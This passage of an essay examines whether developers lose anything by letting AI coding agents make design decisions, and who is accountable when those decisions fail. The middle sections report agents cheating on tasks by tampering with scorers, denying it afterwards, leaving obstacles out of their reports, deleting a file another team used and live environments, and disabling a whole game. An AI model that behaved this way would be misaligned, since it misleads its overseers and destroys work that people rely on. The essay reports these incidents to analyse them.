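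The agent passed about the same share of hidden tests on the clean code (91.3%) as on the messy code (92.1%). On clean code it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. The reduction was largest for tasks that involved several parts of a program, where the agent read about 11% less text. Results varied widely between tasks. In one, replacing functions several hundred lines long with short, named ones cut the agent's reading by 35%, because it could search for the right place. In another, the cleanup spread the work over more functions and the agent read 8% more.

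This partly supports the argument. An agent from early 2026 coped with messy code, and a 7% higher bill may be cheaper than paying people to clean it up. The researchers work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube, so they had no commercial reason to play down the value of clean code. However, the agent passed more than 90% of the tests on both versions of the code, which left little room for a difference that harder tasks might have revealed.

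The experiment also looked at one task at a time, whereas in real projects messy code accumulates. Trivedi and Schmitt describe SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own code as requirements change. Across 36 problems, the code generally became longer and less well structured. In the Cursor study, projects whose complexity or warnings rose went on to add less code, although He and colleagues estimate that complexity would have to rise several-fold to cancel out Cursor's speed gain.

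The argument also assumes that agents do the maintenance. In the projects that Sawada and colleagues followed, people still made 83% of the later changes to agents' files. That share has probably fallen since January 2026. But a team that sometimes needs a person to step in still benefits from code that people can understand, particularly if its developers no longer know the system well.

Most importantly, tidiness is only one of the four kinds of quality. Both versions in each of Trivedi and Schmitt's pairs had the same architecture, so the experiment can't show whether agents cope equally well with a bad one. And a bug that sends a customer the same email twice affects the customer in the same way whether a person or an agent maintains the code.

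### Using an agent and delegating the design

Apart from the clean-code experiment, these studies compare agents' code with people's, or projects and developers that use AI with those that don't. None of them recorded who made the design decisions. Graham Dumpleton, who designed a library without typing its code, would count as an AI user, and so would the developer who merged code without knowing it contained a queue.

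An average over such different users can hide opposite effects. Suppose people decided the architecture in half of the Java projects and those projects ended up with 10% fewer flaws, while the other half left it to the agent and ended up with 12% more. The average would be a 1% rise, almost exactly what Larsen and Moghaddam found. There is no evidence that this happened, but they couldn't have detected it from their data. For the same reason, the increases in complexity don't show that delegating design is harmful. They might come entirely from how agents write functions.

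A study of delegated design would have to keep the agent the same and vary who decides. Researchers could recruit developers who know a codebase and give them features that each require a few structural choices, such as whether to use a queue and where to record sent emails. For a random half of the features, the developer would make those choices before seeing any proposal, and the agent would build the result. For the rest, the agent would choose, and the developer would accept the work if the tests passed. In a third condition, the developer could read the agent's reasons and alternatives before deciding, to test whether careful review is as good as making the choice oneself.

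The researchers would then need to measure each kind of quality separately. They could cut off the mail provider, restart the server and count lost or duplicated emails. Experienced architects could assess the designs without knowing who had made them. Some months later, new developers and new agents could make changes that test the original choices, such as sending a hundred times as many emails. Such a study would be expensive, and it might well find that the agents chose better.

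The nearest existing experiments vary the instructions an agent gets. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) used eleven metrics to measure how four kinds of instruction affected the structure of agents' code. The size of the effect depended on the architecture the agent was adding to. Instructions barely changed one architecture, but it did change when an AI reviewer considered which pieces of code belonged together. This is evidence about how far people can steer the structure, but it doesn't show which structure was better.

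Canedo gave agents the same architecture in five formats, ran a baseline with no architectural guidance, and reports that the baseline confirmed the value of guidance. But the scores largely measured how faithfully the agents followed the specification, so they can't show whether a person's architecture is better than one the agent would have chosen.

The agent's job can also be harder when humans make the design decisions. Canedo cites Constraint Decay, an experiment in which adding architectural constraints to fixed requirements lowered agents' performance by an average of 30 percentage points across 80 tasks and seven models. In CodeSpec, another experiment he cites, agents passed 71.8% of complex tasks when they could run the architectural specification as a set of checks, and 43.8% when they had it only as text. So if the human designs did worse in the proposed study, the researchers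 would have to find out whether the designs were bad or the agents had failed to implement them.

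## Relying on an agent whose judgement may be better

The developer at the online shop never chose the queue, and the shop may be better off for it. An agent that has just read the code and was trained on a huge number of similar systems might find a better way to send emails than a developer in a hurry. If it usually does, the shop loses nothing that matters for the result by delegating the design, and a developer who insists on deciding makes the software worse. Someone who raises this objection can accept every premise of the argument about unseen work and still deny that the missing human judgement is a loss.

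The objection depends on the agent's choices turning out well and on the developer having good grounds to expect that, not on whether an agent can have judgement in Michael Davis's sense. It concerns only the result, and doesn't settle who should answer for a choice that looked right but failed.

### Relying on reasons one can't check

The philosopher John Hardwig defended this kind of reliance in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He argued that someone can have good reasons to believe a claim without having the evidence for it, if they have good reasons to think somebody else has it. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors. The experiment was too large for any one person, and many of the authors wouldn't have known where a particular number in the paper came from. Hardwig thought anyone who tried to work everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs,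 so it is sometimes irrational to make up your own mind.

People need grounds for relying on an expert even when they can't assess the expert's reasons. They can ask whether the expert is competent on the particular question, has a stake in the answer, and is speaking in good faith. A developer who relies on a coding agent therefore needs evidence of how often its decisions on similar questions turn out right, and of whether it describes its work accurately.

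### When review makes the result worse

Checking the agent's choices seems harmless, but reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose the agent chooses correctly with probability *a*. A reviewer catches and corrects a share *c* of the wrong choices, but also overturns a share *f* of the right ones and puts something wrong in their place. Review then repairs (1 − *a*)*c* of all choices and spoils *af* of them. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, review improves the result only when (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *af*, which rearranges to:

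*a* < *c*/(*c* + *f*)

Suppose a reviewer catches 40% of an agent's wrong choices and wrongly overturns 3% of its right ones. Review breaks even when the agent is right 0.4/0.43, or about 93%, of the time. If the agent is more accurate than that, the reviewer does more harm than good, because the right choices they overturn outnumber the wrong ones they catch.

The two mistakes are rarely equally harmful. A missed error might lose customers' orders, while a wrong reversal might only replace a good design with a clumsier one. If a missed error is *k* times as harmful as a wrong reversal, the threshold becomes *kc*/(*kc* + *f*). With *k* = 10, it is 4/4.03, or about 99.3%. If a wrong reversal is ten times as harmful as a missed error, perhaps because it means rebuilding something that worked, the threshold drops to 57%.

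The table shows what the same reviewer would do to 10,000 choices. The last two columns give the net benefit, where one unit equals the harm from one wrong reversal.

| Agent's accuracy | Errors the reviewer repairs | Right choices the reviewer spoils | Net benefit, equal costs | Net benefit, missed errors cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 of 1,000 | 270 | 130 | 3,730 |
| 95% | 200 of 500 | 285 | −85 | 1,715 |
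| 99% | 40 of 100 | 297 | −257 | 103 |
| 99.5% | 20 of 50 | 299 | −279 | −99 |

These figures don't include the reviewer's time. At 95% accuracy and the tenfold loss, each review saves, on average, about 17% of the time needed to put right a wrong reversal. If putting one right takes an hour, a review is worth doing only if it takes less than about ten minutes.

For given costs, the threshold depends only on the ratio of *c* to *f*, so a reviewer can improve a very good agent's work without being a better engineer, if they intervene rarely and for specific reasons. A developer who overturns a choice only when they know something the agent doesn't, such as how long the mail provider's outages last, might catch just 10% of the errors but spoil only one right choice in a thousand. Their threshold would be 99%, even with equal costs.

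The same arithmetic applies when the reviewer is another AI model. Anthropic recently replaced Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, with its own system, and had AI look for flaws in the work. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company describes this as very effective, but adds that Claude could make parts of the system needlessly complicated to guard against problems that might never arise. It says skilled engineers had to restrain Claude, and by doing so those engineers kept *f* down.

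Willison and Alex Garcia had three models search for security faults in Datasette, a data-publishing tool they work on. For most of the faults, one of the two developers produced a test that exposed the problem and the other produced the fix. A test that fails before the fix and passes afterwards is good evidence that the fault was real.

Real values of *c* and *f* are hard to find, especially for architectural choices. *c* probably falls as agents improve, because the obvious mistakes disappear first and reviewers become less watchful. The agent's accuracy is easier to establish, at least where there is an independent way to check whether its work is correct.

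### Large projects with something to check against

In November 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) released AWS Emulator, which imitates more than 200 AWS services on a developer's own computer so that people and agents can test software without an AWS account. Goldberg (2026) says in *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* that thousands of agents wrote it and that the team neither wrote nor reviewed any of the code. Willison notes that the project recorded 29,684 saved changes in its first three weeks.

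Goldberg started with a short prompt asking Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to write tests for a service, correct them until they passed against the real AWS, and then build an emulator that passed the same tests. In 15 minutes Kiro produced a passable copy of Amazon's Simple Queue Service, the kind of queue the shop might use. It built the rest of AWS over a weekend, with obvious gaps. Goldberg says that making the emulator fit for customers still took "serious engineering effort" on the guardrails around the agents.

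*AWS Emulator and the engineer's job when agents write the code* (Sivasubramanian, 2026) gives an example of what the tests cover. When one program takes a message from the queue, the message should stay hidden from others until a set time runs out. The agents had to find out exactly how the real service does this and copy it. They didn't have to decide whether hiding messages was a good design, because Amazon's engineers had already decided that.

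The emulator doesn't match AWS exactly. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Emulator for Local Testing of 200+ Services by Coding Agents* (2026), it comes with published scores for how closely it matches AWS, and has documented limits that affect permissions, regions and data held in memory. Sivasubramanian also recalls that testing an early Amazon system in a detailed simulation helped the team remove most of the bugs that depended on the order of events, but that running the system on real servers then exposed different problems.

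A proof checker is a stricter test. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in 1995. They followed a simplified version of Wiles's proof and wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The work took 11 days and 13 million lines. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, directed the agents, and his only mathematical input was occasional high-level instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon. A separate program confirmed that the agents had proved the right statement rather than an easier one that resembled it.

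People contributed more to how the agents worked together. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. Peng and his collaborators at Columbia University had designed a platform that recorded how each statement depended on others, and the agents succeeded after moving to it.

Two months later, the agents needed less of that help. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without the platform or a researcher steering them. They started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the earlier project, and coordinated through an ordinary shared database.

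The new proof was also one-seventh as long as the old one. Lean accepted both because it checks whether each step follows, not whether the proof could be simpler. Length matters a great deal to anyone who wants to build on the proof, even if it matters little when the only aim is to know that the theorem is true.

A team that relies on a checker instead of reading the work also has to be sure that the checker is correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in the proof checker Lean that let it accept a very short bogus proof of the theorem. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

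These projects support AWS engineer Brooker's prediction, in *Agentic software development hypothesis* (2026), that any coding task with a complete specification will become trivial. Moving a working program to a new language or platform is a similar case, because the old version shows what the new one should do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the new models helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

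### Architecture has no answer key

The emulator keeps its data in memory because Goldberg's prompt asked for that. This is sensible for a testing tool, where little is lost if the data disappears when the program stops. At the shop, the same design loses customers' emails whenever the server restarts. Both queues could pass every test of how messages go in and come out. Whether memory is good enough depends on how much harm losing a message would do and how much extra infrastructure the team is willing to run.

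Once the shop decides that a restart must not lose any email, an agent can write a test for that and build a queue that passes. But most architectural decisions also involve aims that nobody has turned into a test, such as keeping the system cheap to run, easy to change and simple enough for the present staff to maintain. These aims conflict, and the team can't write a test in advance that specifies how much of one to give up for another.

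Direct tests of the newest models on such decisions are hard to find. FrontierCode 2.0 comes fairly close, because it measures whether the maintainers of open-source projects would merge a model's code. *Anthropic发布Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% at its highest computing setting, against 32.4% for Fable 5.1. That is a large gain in ten weeks. But a maintainer might reject code for a bug or its style, so the score doesn't isolate architecture. Maintainers also judge code before its consequences are known.

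The experiments described earlier have other limits. Amplifying recorded which tools agents chose, but not whether they chose well. Canedo mostly scored how closely agents followed an architecture they were given.

Researchers could build a better test from old decisions whose results are known. For example, they could give an agent a company's code and plans from 2020, ask whether to split the system into separate services, and compare its answer with what happened. But the model's training data may include the outcome, and nobody knows how the rejected option would have turned out.

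A team could instead judge an agent by its record, as Hardwig's layperson might judge an expert. But an agent's record on architecture builds up slowly, and the models change quickly. Willison's chart shows Anthropic releasing new models on nine dates between February and September 2026. If an agent chooses a message queue in January and the choice turns out to be a mistake the following winter, the team learns something about a model it probably no longer uses.

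Nobody can say with much confidence whether a current agent is above or below the review threshold for architectural decisions. This is equally a problem for the objection, which assumes the agent has better judgement, and for critics who assume the developer does.

### Whether to believe the agent's report

A developer who doesn't read the code depends on the agent's account of it. Paxton (2026), in *What Remains of Software Engineering*, thinks having a person review every line is increasingly a waste of time. Paxton would have agents review the code and a person read their report, to check that the change was worth making and goes in the right direction. This works only if the report is accurate and leaves out nothing important.

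The security company Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work or crossing a boundary they should respect. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%, though with wide uncertainty (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5).

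Faisal describes a case in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Anyone who checked only whether free space had increased would have thought the task had succeeded.

The rates can't be applied directly to a developer's daily work, which may offer fewer or different shortcuts than the test scenarios. But they differ so much between models that some models' work needs far more checking than others'.

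A developer could audit finished tasks at random to estimate how often an agent cheats. Suppose the audits always detect cheating and the rates in daily work match Gray Swan's. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one case, the developer would need to audit 4 tasks from an agent that cheats 62.8% of the time, 72 at a rate of 4.1%, and 373 at 0.8%. A few audits are therefore enough to expose an agent that cheats often but not to confirm that an agent rarely cheats.

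Asking the agent whether it cheated may not help. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested on cybersecurity tasks had cheated. Most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

An agent that behaves honestly during a task can also mislead by leaving things out of its report. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. OpenAI said in November 2026 that this new model and GPT-6.2 Sol took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

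At the shop, an agent that couldn't reach the mail provider's test account might check its retry code against a stand-in that accepts every message. It could truthfully report that all the tests passed. The developer would reasonably conclude that the emails would still be sent eventually if the provider had an outage, though nobody had tested that.

Some of these omissions are easy to reduce. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex cut them substantially, and Schmalbach's models usually reported the limits of their work once the instructions required it. A developer can ask what the agent was unable to do and rerun the tests with the provider switched off. A claim that the agent considered a direct call and rejected it for good reasons is harder to check, because the developer would have to judge the reasons.

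### What better agents would leave unsolved

Better models should make fewer technical mistakes, and their developers can train them to report obstacles and ask more questions. Paxton expects agents to take over execution completely, but still to need help deciding which problems are worth solving and to struggle with "taste", a sense of what is good. Paxton attributes this partly to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error that works best on problems with clear objectives, which most real problems lack. This weakness may be temporary, because training could improve.

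Even an agent with perfect technical judgement could not use facts that nobody had given it. In a passage Willison quotes, the programmer Armin Ronacher describes the shared understanding behind a software project, including what its concepts mean, who owns which part, and why the system is built the way it is. People rarely write this down in one place. Ronacher thinks some of the slowness of working together helped to maintain this understanding. To change a colleague's storage code, you had to read it and ask questions, and you both found out whether you still agreed about how the system worked. If agents make those conversations unnecessary, the team may have less shared understanding to pass on to the agents.

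Companies can partly solve this by giving agents more access instead of waiting for better models. An agent that could read the shop's messages and meeting notes might learn that the shop plans to change mail provider in the spring. It couldn't learn about a plan the owner hadn't yet mentioned to anyone.

An agent also needs to know what the people it works for value. When Jacob Sansbury's team at the online game Spawn asked GPT-6 Astra to apply fixes from a security review, Astra disabled every feature and marked each one to be turned on again once the fixes were done. This secured the insecure parts of the game, but only by making the whole game unusable.

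A better agent wouldn't do that, since almost any owner wants a game that people can play. But it would still face milder versions of the same choice, where the right answer depends entirely on what the owner wants. For example, if the mail provider's confirmation gets lost, the shop can resend the email and risk a duplicate, or do nothing and risk the customer never getting one. Technical knowledge can reduce both risks, but it can't determine which is worse for this shop.

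The agent might predict the owner's answer, perhaps better than the developer could. But the prediction would be right only because it matched what the owner wanted. If the owner had never thought about the question, or two owners disagreed, there might not yet be an answer to predict.

Deciding what the shop should value is mostly management judgement. If agents become reliably better at the technical side, the critics will be right that developers have become managers, but the software may improve as a result. Those managers would still need to know enough to recognise when a technical detail, such as whether to resend an unconfirmed email, affects something they care about, unless the agent reliably pointed such details out.

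## Accountability for decisions an agent made

Suppose the online shop's server restarts with 400 emails waiting in memory, and 400 customers never hear that their parcels are on the way. The agent chose to keep the emails in memory, but the owner can't make it face the consequences. Somebody at the shop will have to explain what happened and put it right.

Doing work, being accountable for it and being legally liable for it are separate things. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and bear the consequences if it was wrong. Most teams would give that duty to the developer who merged the code, even though the agent wrote it. A developer can be accountable for a bad design even if it never leads to a court case. Liability is what a court can enforce, usually by ordering someone to pay. When an employee's mistake harms a customer, the employer normally pays, and a company can be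 liable even if nobody there was careless.

A team can make someone accountable for a system just by writing their name next to it. Whether that is fair or useful depends on three conditions. The person must have known what had been decided and what could go wrong, or have been able to find out with reasonable effort. They must have had both the right and the time to change or stop the work. And they need to be able to explain the choice.

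The developer who merged the agent's queue of changes had the right to reject it, but didn't know what the agent had decided and can't give reasons for it. Not knowing is a poor excuse if they had a free hour and didn't look, but a better one if their manager expected them to merge thirty changes that day.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

Long before coding agents existed, engineers had to answer for decisions they delegated to other people. The case they cite most often is probably the walkway collapse at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri. Three walkways hung from the atrium roof on steel rods, with the second-floor walkway directly beneath the fourth-floor one. Those two fell on 17 July 1981, about a year after the hotel opened. *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues, 1982), the official investigation by the US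 National Bureau of Standards, counted 113 dead and 186 injured. Hoke (2007), a lawyer for the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), gives 114 deaths.

The original drawings showed six long rods running from the roof down through the steel beams of both walkways. A nut and washer under each beam supported it, so each connection carried only its own walkway's share of the load, *P*. The steel fabricator's drawings replaced each long rod with two shorter ones, one from the roof to the fourth-floor beam and the other from that beam to the second-floor beam. Each fourth-floor connection then had to carry both walkways' shares, or 2*P*.

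Two people hanging on a rope are in the same situation. If both grip the rope, each person supports only their own weight. If the lower one lets go and grabs the other's legs, the upper person has to support both of them.

Marshall and colleagues calculated the loads the building code required engineers to design for, and tested copies of the connection to measure how much it could hold.

| Fourth-floor connection | One long rod (as drawn) | Two rods (as built) |
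|---|---|---|
| Design load | 20.3 kips (*P*) | 40.7 kips (2*P*) |
| Strength expected under the code, at least 1.67 times the design load | 33.9 kips | 68 kips |
| Estimated actual strength | 20.5 kips | 18.6 kips |
| Actual strength as a share of expected | 60% | 27% |

The original connection, with the long rods, was therefore too weak to meet the code, but it would have held the people who were there that evening. As built, the walkways could barely support their own weight. The investigators estimated that at most 63 people were on the two walkways when they fell.

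### How nobody calculated the connection

Jack Gillum's firm did the structural engineering for the Hyatt Regency. Gillum was the engineer of record, the licensed engineer whose seal goes on the drawings, and Daniel Duncan ran the project from day to day. *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* (Rechtien, 2014) reports Duncan's testimony that he had intended the fabricator to design the connections. But his drawings left out the loads, and the fabricator took the connections shown on them to be finished designs.

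Hoke recounts that the fabricator then asked for the two-rod change by telephone, and the engineer agreed, expecting a written request that never came. The fabricator became too busy and passed the drawings to an outside detailer, who also assumed that somebody had designed the connection. When the drawings came back with a request for quick approval, a technician at Gillum's firm reviewed them without calculating the connection's strength, although the firm's policy called for a detailed check of such connections. The drawings ended up with review stamps from the contractor, the structural engineer and the architect.

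Gillum said that he was responsible for about ten associates, each supervising six or seven projects, and that he couldn't personally oversee every part of the design. ASCE's conduct committee didn't accept this and recommended expelling him. Its board instead called him "vicariously responsible", found no gross negligence, and suspended him for three years.

Missouri's licensing authorities took a harsher view. After a 27-day hearing, a state commission found Gillum, Duncan and the firm grossly negligent, and all three lost their licences. An appeals court upheld the decision in 1988. Rechtien explains that the court held Gillum responsible for the connections because of his seal, "whether he in fact designs them himself or not". Gillum had argued that engineers customarily left such connections to the fabricator, but the court ruled that custom couldn't override the state's licensing law.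 It also treated his refusal to accept responsibility as misconduct in itself.

The ruling separates accountability from liability. Victims who sue for negligence must show that it caused their injuries. The court said causation was irrelevant in a disciplinary case, which concerns how the engineers did their job. It also held that the care an engineer owes grows with the harm the design could do.

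### Where the comparison with software fails

The developer who merged the shop's queue also approved a choice without examining it, but the agent had at least made that choice. At the Hyatt, nobody designed the connection, because the engineer and the fabricator each thought the other had. An agent's design may be good even if nobody examines it, but a connection that nobody had calculated could only have been safe by luck.

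It was also possible to calculate whether the connection was strong enough. Any structural engineer who did the arithmetic would have found it too weak, so it was easy to establish afterwards that nobody had checked. No standard comparable to a building code specifies how long a shop should keep retrying an email, and two careful developers might disagree about it.

Software is also easier to test and correct. The shop can switch off the mail provider in a test copy of its system for almost nothing, and it can replace the queue after the first emails go missing. A missing email doesn't kill anyone, so by the court's principle the developer owes less care than Gillum did. These differences don't excuse leaving an infusion pump's code unexamined, because a fault there could kill a patient.

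The shop is worse off in one respect, because Duncan could testify years later about what he had intended, whereas any explanation the agent gave for choosing the queue would be a guess unless somebody had kept a record.

### Responsible charge

US states require a licensed engineer to approve certain kinds of work, and that engineer must be in "responsible charge" of it. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) defines this as "being actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion". Reviewing finished drawings isn't enough if the engineer took no part in developing the design.

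Training slides from North Carolina's transport department, NCDOT (2026), summarise the state's rule for sealing engineering work. The engineer must have direct control of the work and full professional knowledge of it, and must be able to answer questions about the decisions. These requirements are very close to the three conditions for accountability. The rule is useful because engineers are supposed to meet the requirements before they seal the work, so a seal should mean more than that someone has agreed to take the blame.

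This standard is hard to meet for anyone who directs coding agents. A developer who first sees the queue in a pull request would fail it, however carefully they read the code. The professor who spent 12 weeks directing agents was involved from conception to completion, but would have trouble claiming full professional knowledge of code he mostly hadn't read.

Professional bodies still hold engineers responsible for work done with AI. AI guidelines from the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, approved in July 2025, make licensees completely responsible for their work, however much AI contributed. Licensees must also keep calculations, drawings, and input and output data to demonstrate responsible charge. *Professional Practice*, guidance from NCSEA, a US council of structural engineers' associations, tells engineers to validate AI output just as they would an intern's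 work. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) likewise leaves responsibility for the final decision with the engineer.

### An ethics opinion on AI-drafted designs

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applied the idea to a case in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. An environmental engineer, "Engineer A", had to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and also had to design changes to the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The mentor who used to review A's drafts had just retired. A used AI for both jobs, including a newly released drafting tool that A had never tried.

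A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for phrases the AI might have copied, but gave the designs only a cursory review and made a few adjustments for the site. The client was broadly satisfied with the report but found that the designs had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

The board reached three conclusions:

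- Using AI for the report was partly ethical. A was competent and had checked the text, but had put the client's private information into an open tool without permission and hadn't cited the technical sources.
- Using AI to draft the designs was not unethical in itself. A acted unethically by failing to keep responsible charge of the tool and its output before sealing the documents.
- A had no general duty to tell the client about the AI unless their contract required it, although the board favoured disclosure when AI plays a substantial part.

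The third conclusion doesn't fit well with the board's own argument that AI had shaped the documents enough to warrant disclosure under the rule about giving credit.

The first two conclusions are more useful for software. The board compared AI to an engineering intern, whose supervisor should set the constraints, challenge the recommendations and understand the result before accepting it. It accepted that A had kept direction and control of the report, even though a machine wrote the first draft, because A knew the subject and verified the contents. So the board doesn't seem to require engineers to produce the first version themselves. But a proper review should have caught the errors in the designs. The opinion doesn't consider an engineer who reviews an AI's design carefully and still misses an omission, as could easily happen with the shop's lack of protection against duplicate emails.

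Most software developers hold no engineering licence, so none of this binds them. The US introduced a licensing exam for software engineers in 2013, but the council that ran it dropped it after 2019, by which time only 81 people had taken it. NSPE's *Position Statement No. 03-1774* (2023), which has no legal force, calls for people who design or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety to be held to the same standards as licensed engineers.

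A developer therefore has no licence to lose, which removes a strong reason to be careful. Developers also lack the legal duty that a licensed engineer can cite when refusing to seal a design, so a developer who refuses to merge an agent's work may have only their own opinion to offer a manager who wants to meet a deadline.

### An outage at Amazon

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report in which four in five organisations had experienced outages because of AI code. That figure counts organisations with at least one such outage, so it doesn't show whether outages have become more common. Companies seldom publish enough about an outage to show who was held accountable for it. One exception is an outage involving Kiro, Amazon's coding agent.

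In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending on Amazon's cloud, was down for 13 hours. The Stack places the outage in China. The *Financial Times*, as quoted in the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, reported that engineers had let the AI coding agent Kiro make certain changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026) adds that the engineers had let Kiro work with minimal oversight, and that one engineer called the incident entirely foreseeable.

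Amazon disputed much of this. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, it blamed a misconfigured role (incorrect access permissions) and said the same could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It called the outage an extremely limited event affecting one service, and said no customer had enquired about it. Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim that a second incident had affected AWS.

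Both explanations of the 13-hour outage may be right. Kiro could delete the environment only because somebody had given it overly broad permissions. But a person with the same permissions would probably have hesitated before deleting a live system to make a change. When Amazon compares Kiro with other tools, it is right about the permissions but leaves out Kiro's decision to delete the environment.

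Amazon answered for the outage as a company and attributed it to user error, without naming anyone in its public statement. The user was one of its own engineers, and the agent was a product that Amazon sells, so the company had a commercial reason to blame the person rather than the agent. But Amazon also added several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems, so it treated the outage as a weakness in how the company worked and not only as one engineer's mistake.

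The Stack contrasts this with an earlier incident at Replit, a company that sells an AI app builder. When Replit's agent destroyed a customer's live data in 2025, chief executive Amjad Masad apologised publicly and called the incident "unacceptable". Replit couldn't easily have blamed an employee, because the customer was using the agent.

### Does the person who ships the code answer for all of it?

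The Pragmatic Engineer places responsibility for an outage like Amazon's on the engineer who lets the tool run unchecked. Nobody blames the text editor when an engineer deletes two lines of code and the server crashes. A participant in the EuroPLoP discussion reported by van Heesch and colleagues took the same view: "It should never be 'the AI did it'." Since checking the work had been their task, this participant would openly say that they had decided to release it.

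Under this rule, everyone knows whom to ask about a change, and the developer has a good reason to look at it before merging. Another participant, speaking as a lawyer, wanted "one human who is accountable and who I can punish".

ploeh blog's *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* reaches a similar answer by predicting how everyone else will behave. If AI-written software costs people money or lives, the model can't be held accountable, and its provider will reply that nobody was meant to use it without supervision. Your manager will point out that the company paid you to be the technical one. The hunt for a scapegoat, the post warns, usually ends at the bottom of the organisation.

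The post's example is James Liang, an engineer who went to prison over Volkswagen's emissions scandal. His case shows that courts will punish individual engineers, but he knew what the software did and had pleaded guilty to taking part in a deliberate fraud. A developer who failed to notice an agent's bad choice is in a very different position.

Critics of the rule also worry about the search for a scapegoat. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. Like the crumple zone that absorbs the force of a crash to protect a car's driver, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.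 Much of the blame went to the pilots, although years of automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

A developer with eight agents could be in the same position. In the earlier example, that developer could properly look into 16 of the agents' 320 choices in a day, but their name would still be on the other 304.

Whether this is unfair depends largely on who decided to run eight agents. A developer who started them to finish early can reasonably answer for the result, including the parts they had no time to review. If the employer set a target that nobody could meet while reviewing properly, the employer made the decision that mattered. At the software firm that told its engineers to double their output, for example, people ended up reviewing a smaller share of the changes. Gillum's workload didn't excuse him, but he ran his own firm and could have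 withheld his seal. A junior developer may be unable to refuse either the target or the agents.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a different problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We normally hold people responsible only for what they can control, and to control a machine they have to be able to predict roughly what it will do. Matthias argued that neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that learns can do this. If such a machine does harm, there may be no one it would be right to blame. Society would then have to give up these machines or accept this gap in responsibility.

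Coding agents fit this argument only in part. Nobody could have predicted that the agent would choose a queue, but the developer could have read the code before it ran. The gap is wider when an agent acts directly on a live system, as Kiro did. Even then, somebody decided what the agent could access. That person is accountable for giving access to an agent known to make mistakes, even if they didn't know which mistake it would make.

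That reply makes someone responsible for the decision to delegate, but it doesn't explain the design. The shop's developer can say why they trusted the agent with the emails. But if they never looked into the choice, they can't say why the emails were in memory, which the colleague who has to fix the problem needs to know.

### Vendor liability or enough people

The EuroPLoP participants agreed that a human must always be accountable, but some doubted that one person could answer for a huge system that agents had built. van Heesch and colleagues report two alternatives from the discussion. The AI's supplier could compensate people for damage, as some propose for self-driving cars, or the organisation using the AI could employ enough staff to really oversee the system.

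Vendor liability makes most sense for faults that recur across many customers. If an agent regularly deletes live systems when it gets stuck, its vendor can see the pattern and change the product, which no single customer can do. Liability makes less sense for choices that depend on the customer's situation. The vendor didn't know how often the shop's server restarts or how much a lost email matters there, and may have had no way to find out. Even with compensation, the shop would still have to understand and repair its own software.

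Having enough developers to review agents' decisions would restore knowledge and control, but it would be expensive. If one developer can properly review 16 decisions a day, eight agents would need 20 developers. A team could reduce that number by having people review only the decisions that are both uncertain and hard to change. If these were a quarter of the total, five developers would be enough, provided someone could reliably identify those decisions. Amazon's peer review applies this approach on a small scale, with a second person reviewing only requests for access to live systems, whether from an agent or an engineer.

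### What open-source projects require

Large open-source projects have had to decide quickly who is accountable for code an agent wrote, because they accept code from strangers and a few maintainers have to review it. Some hold the person who submits the code responsible for it.

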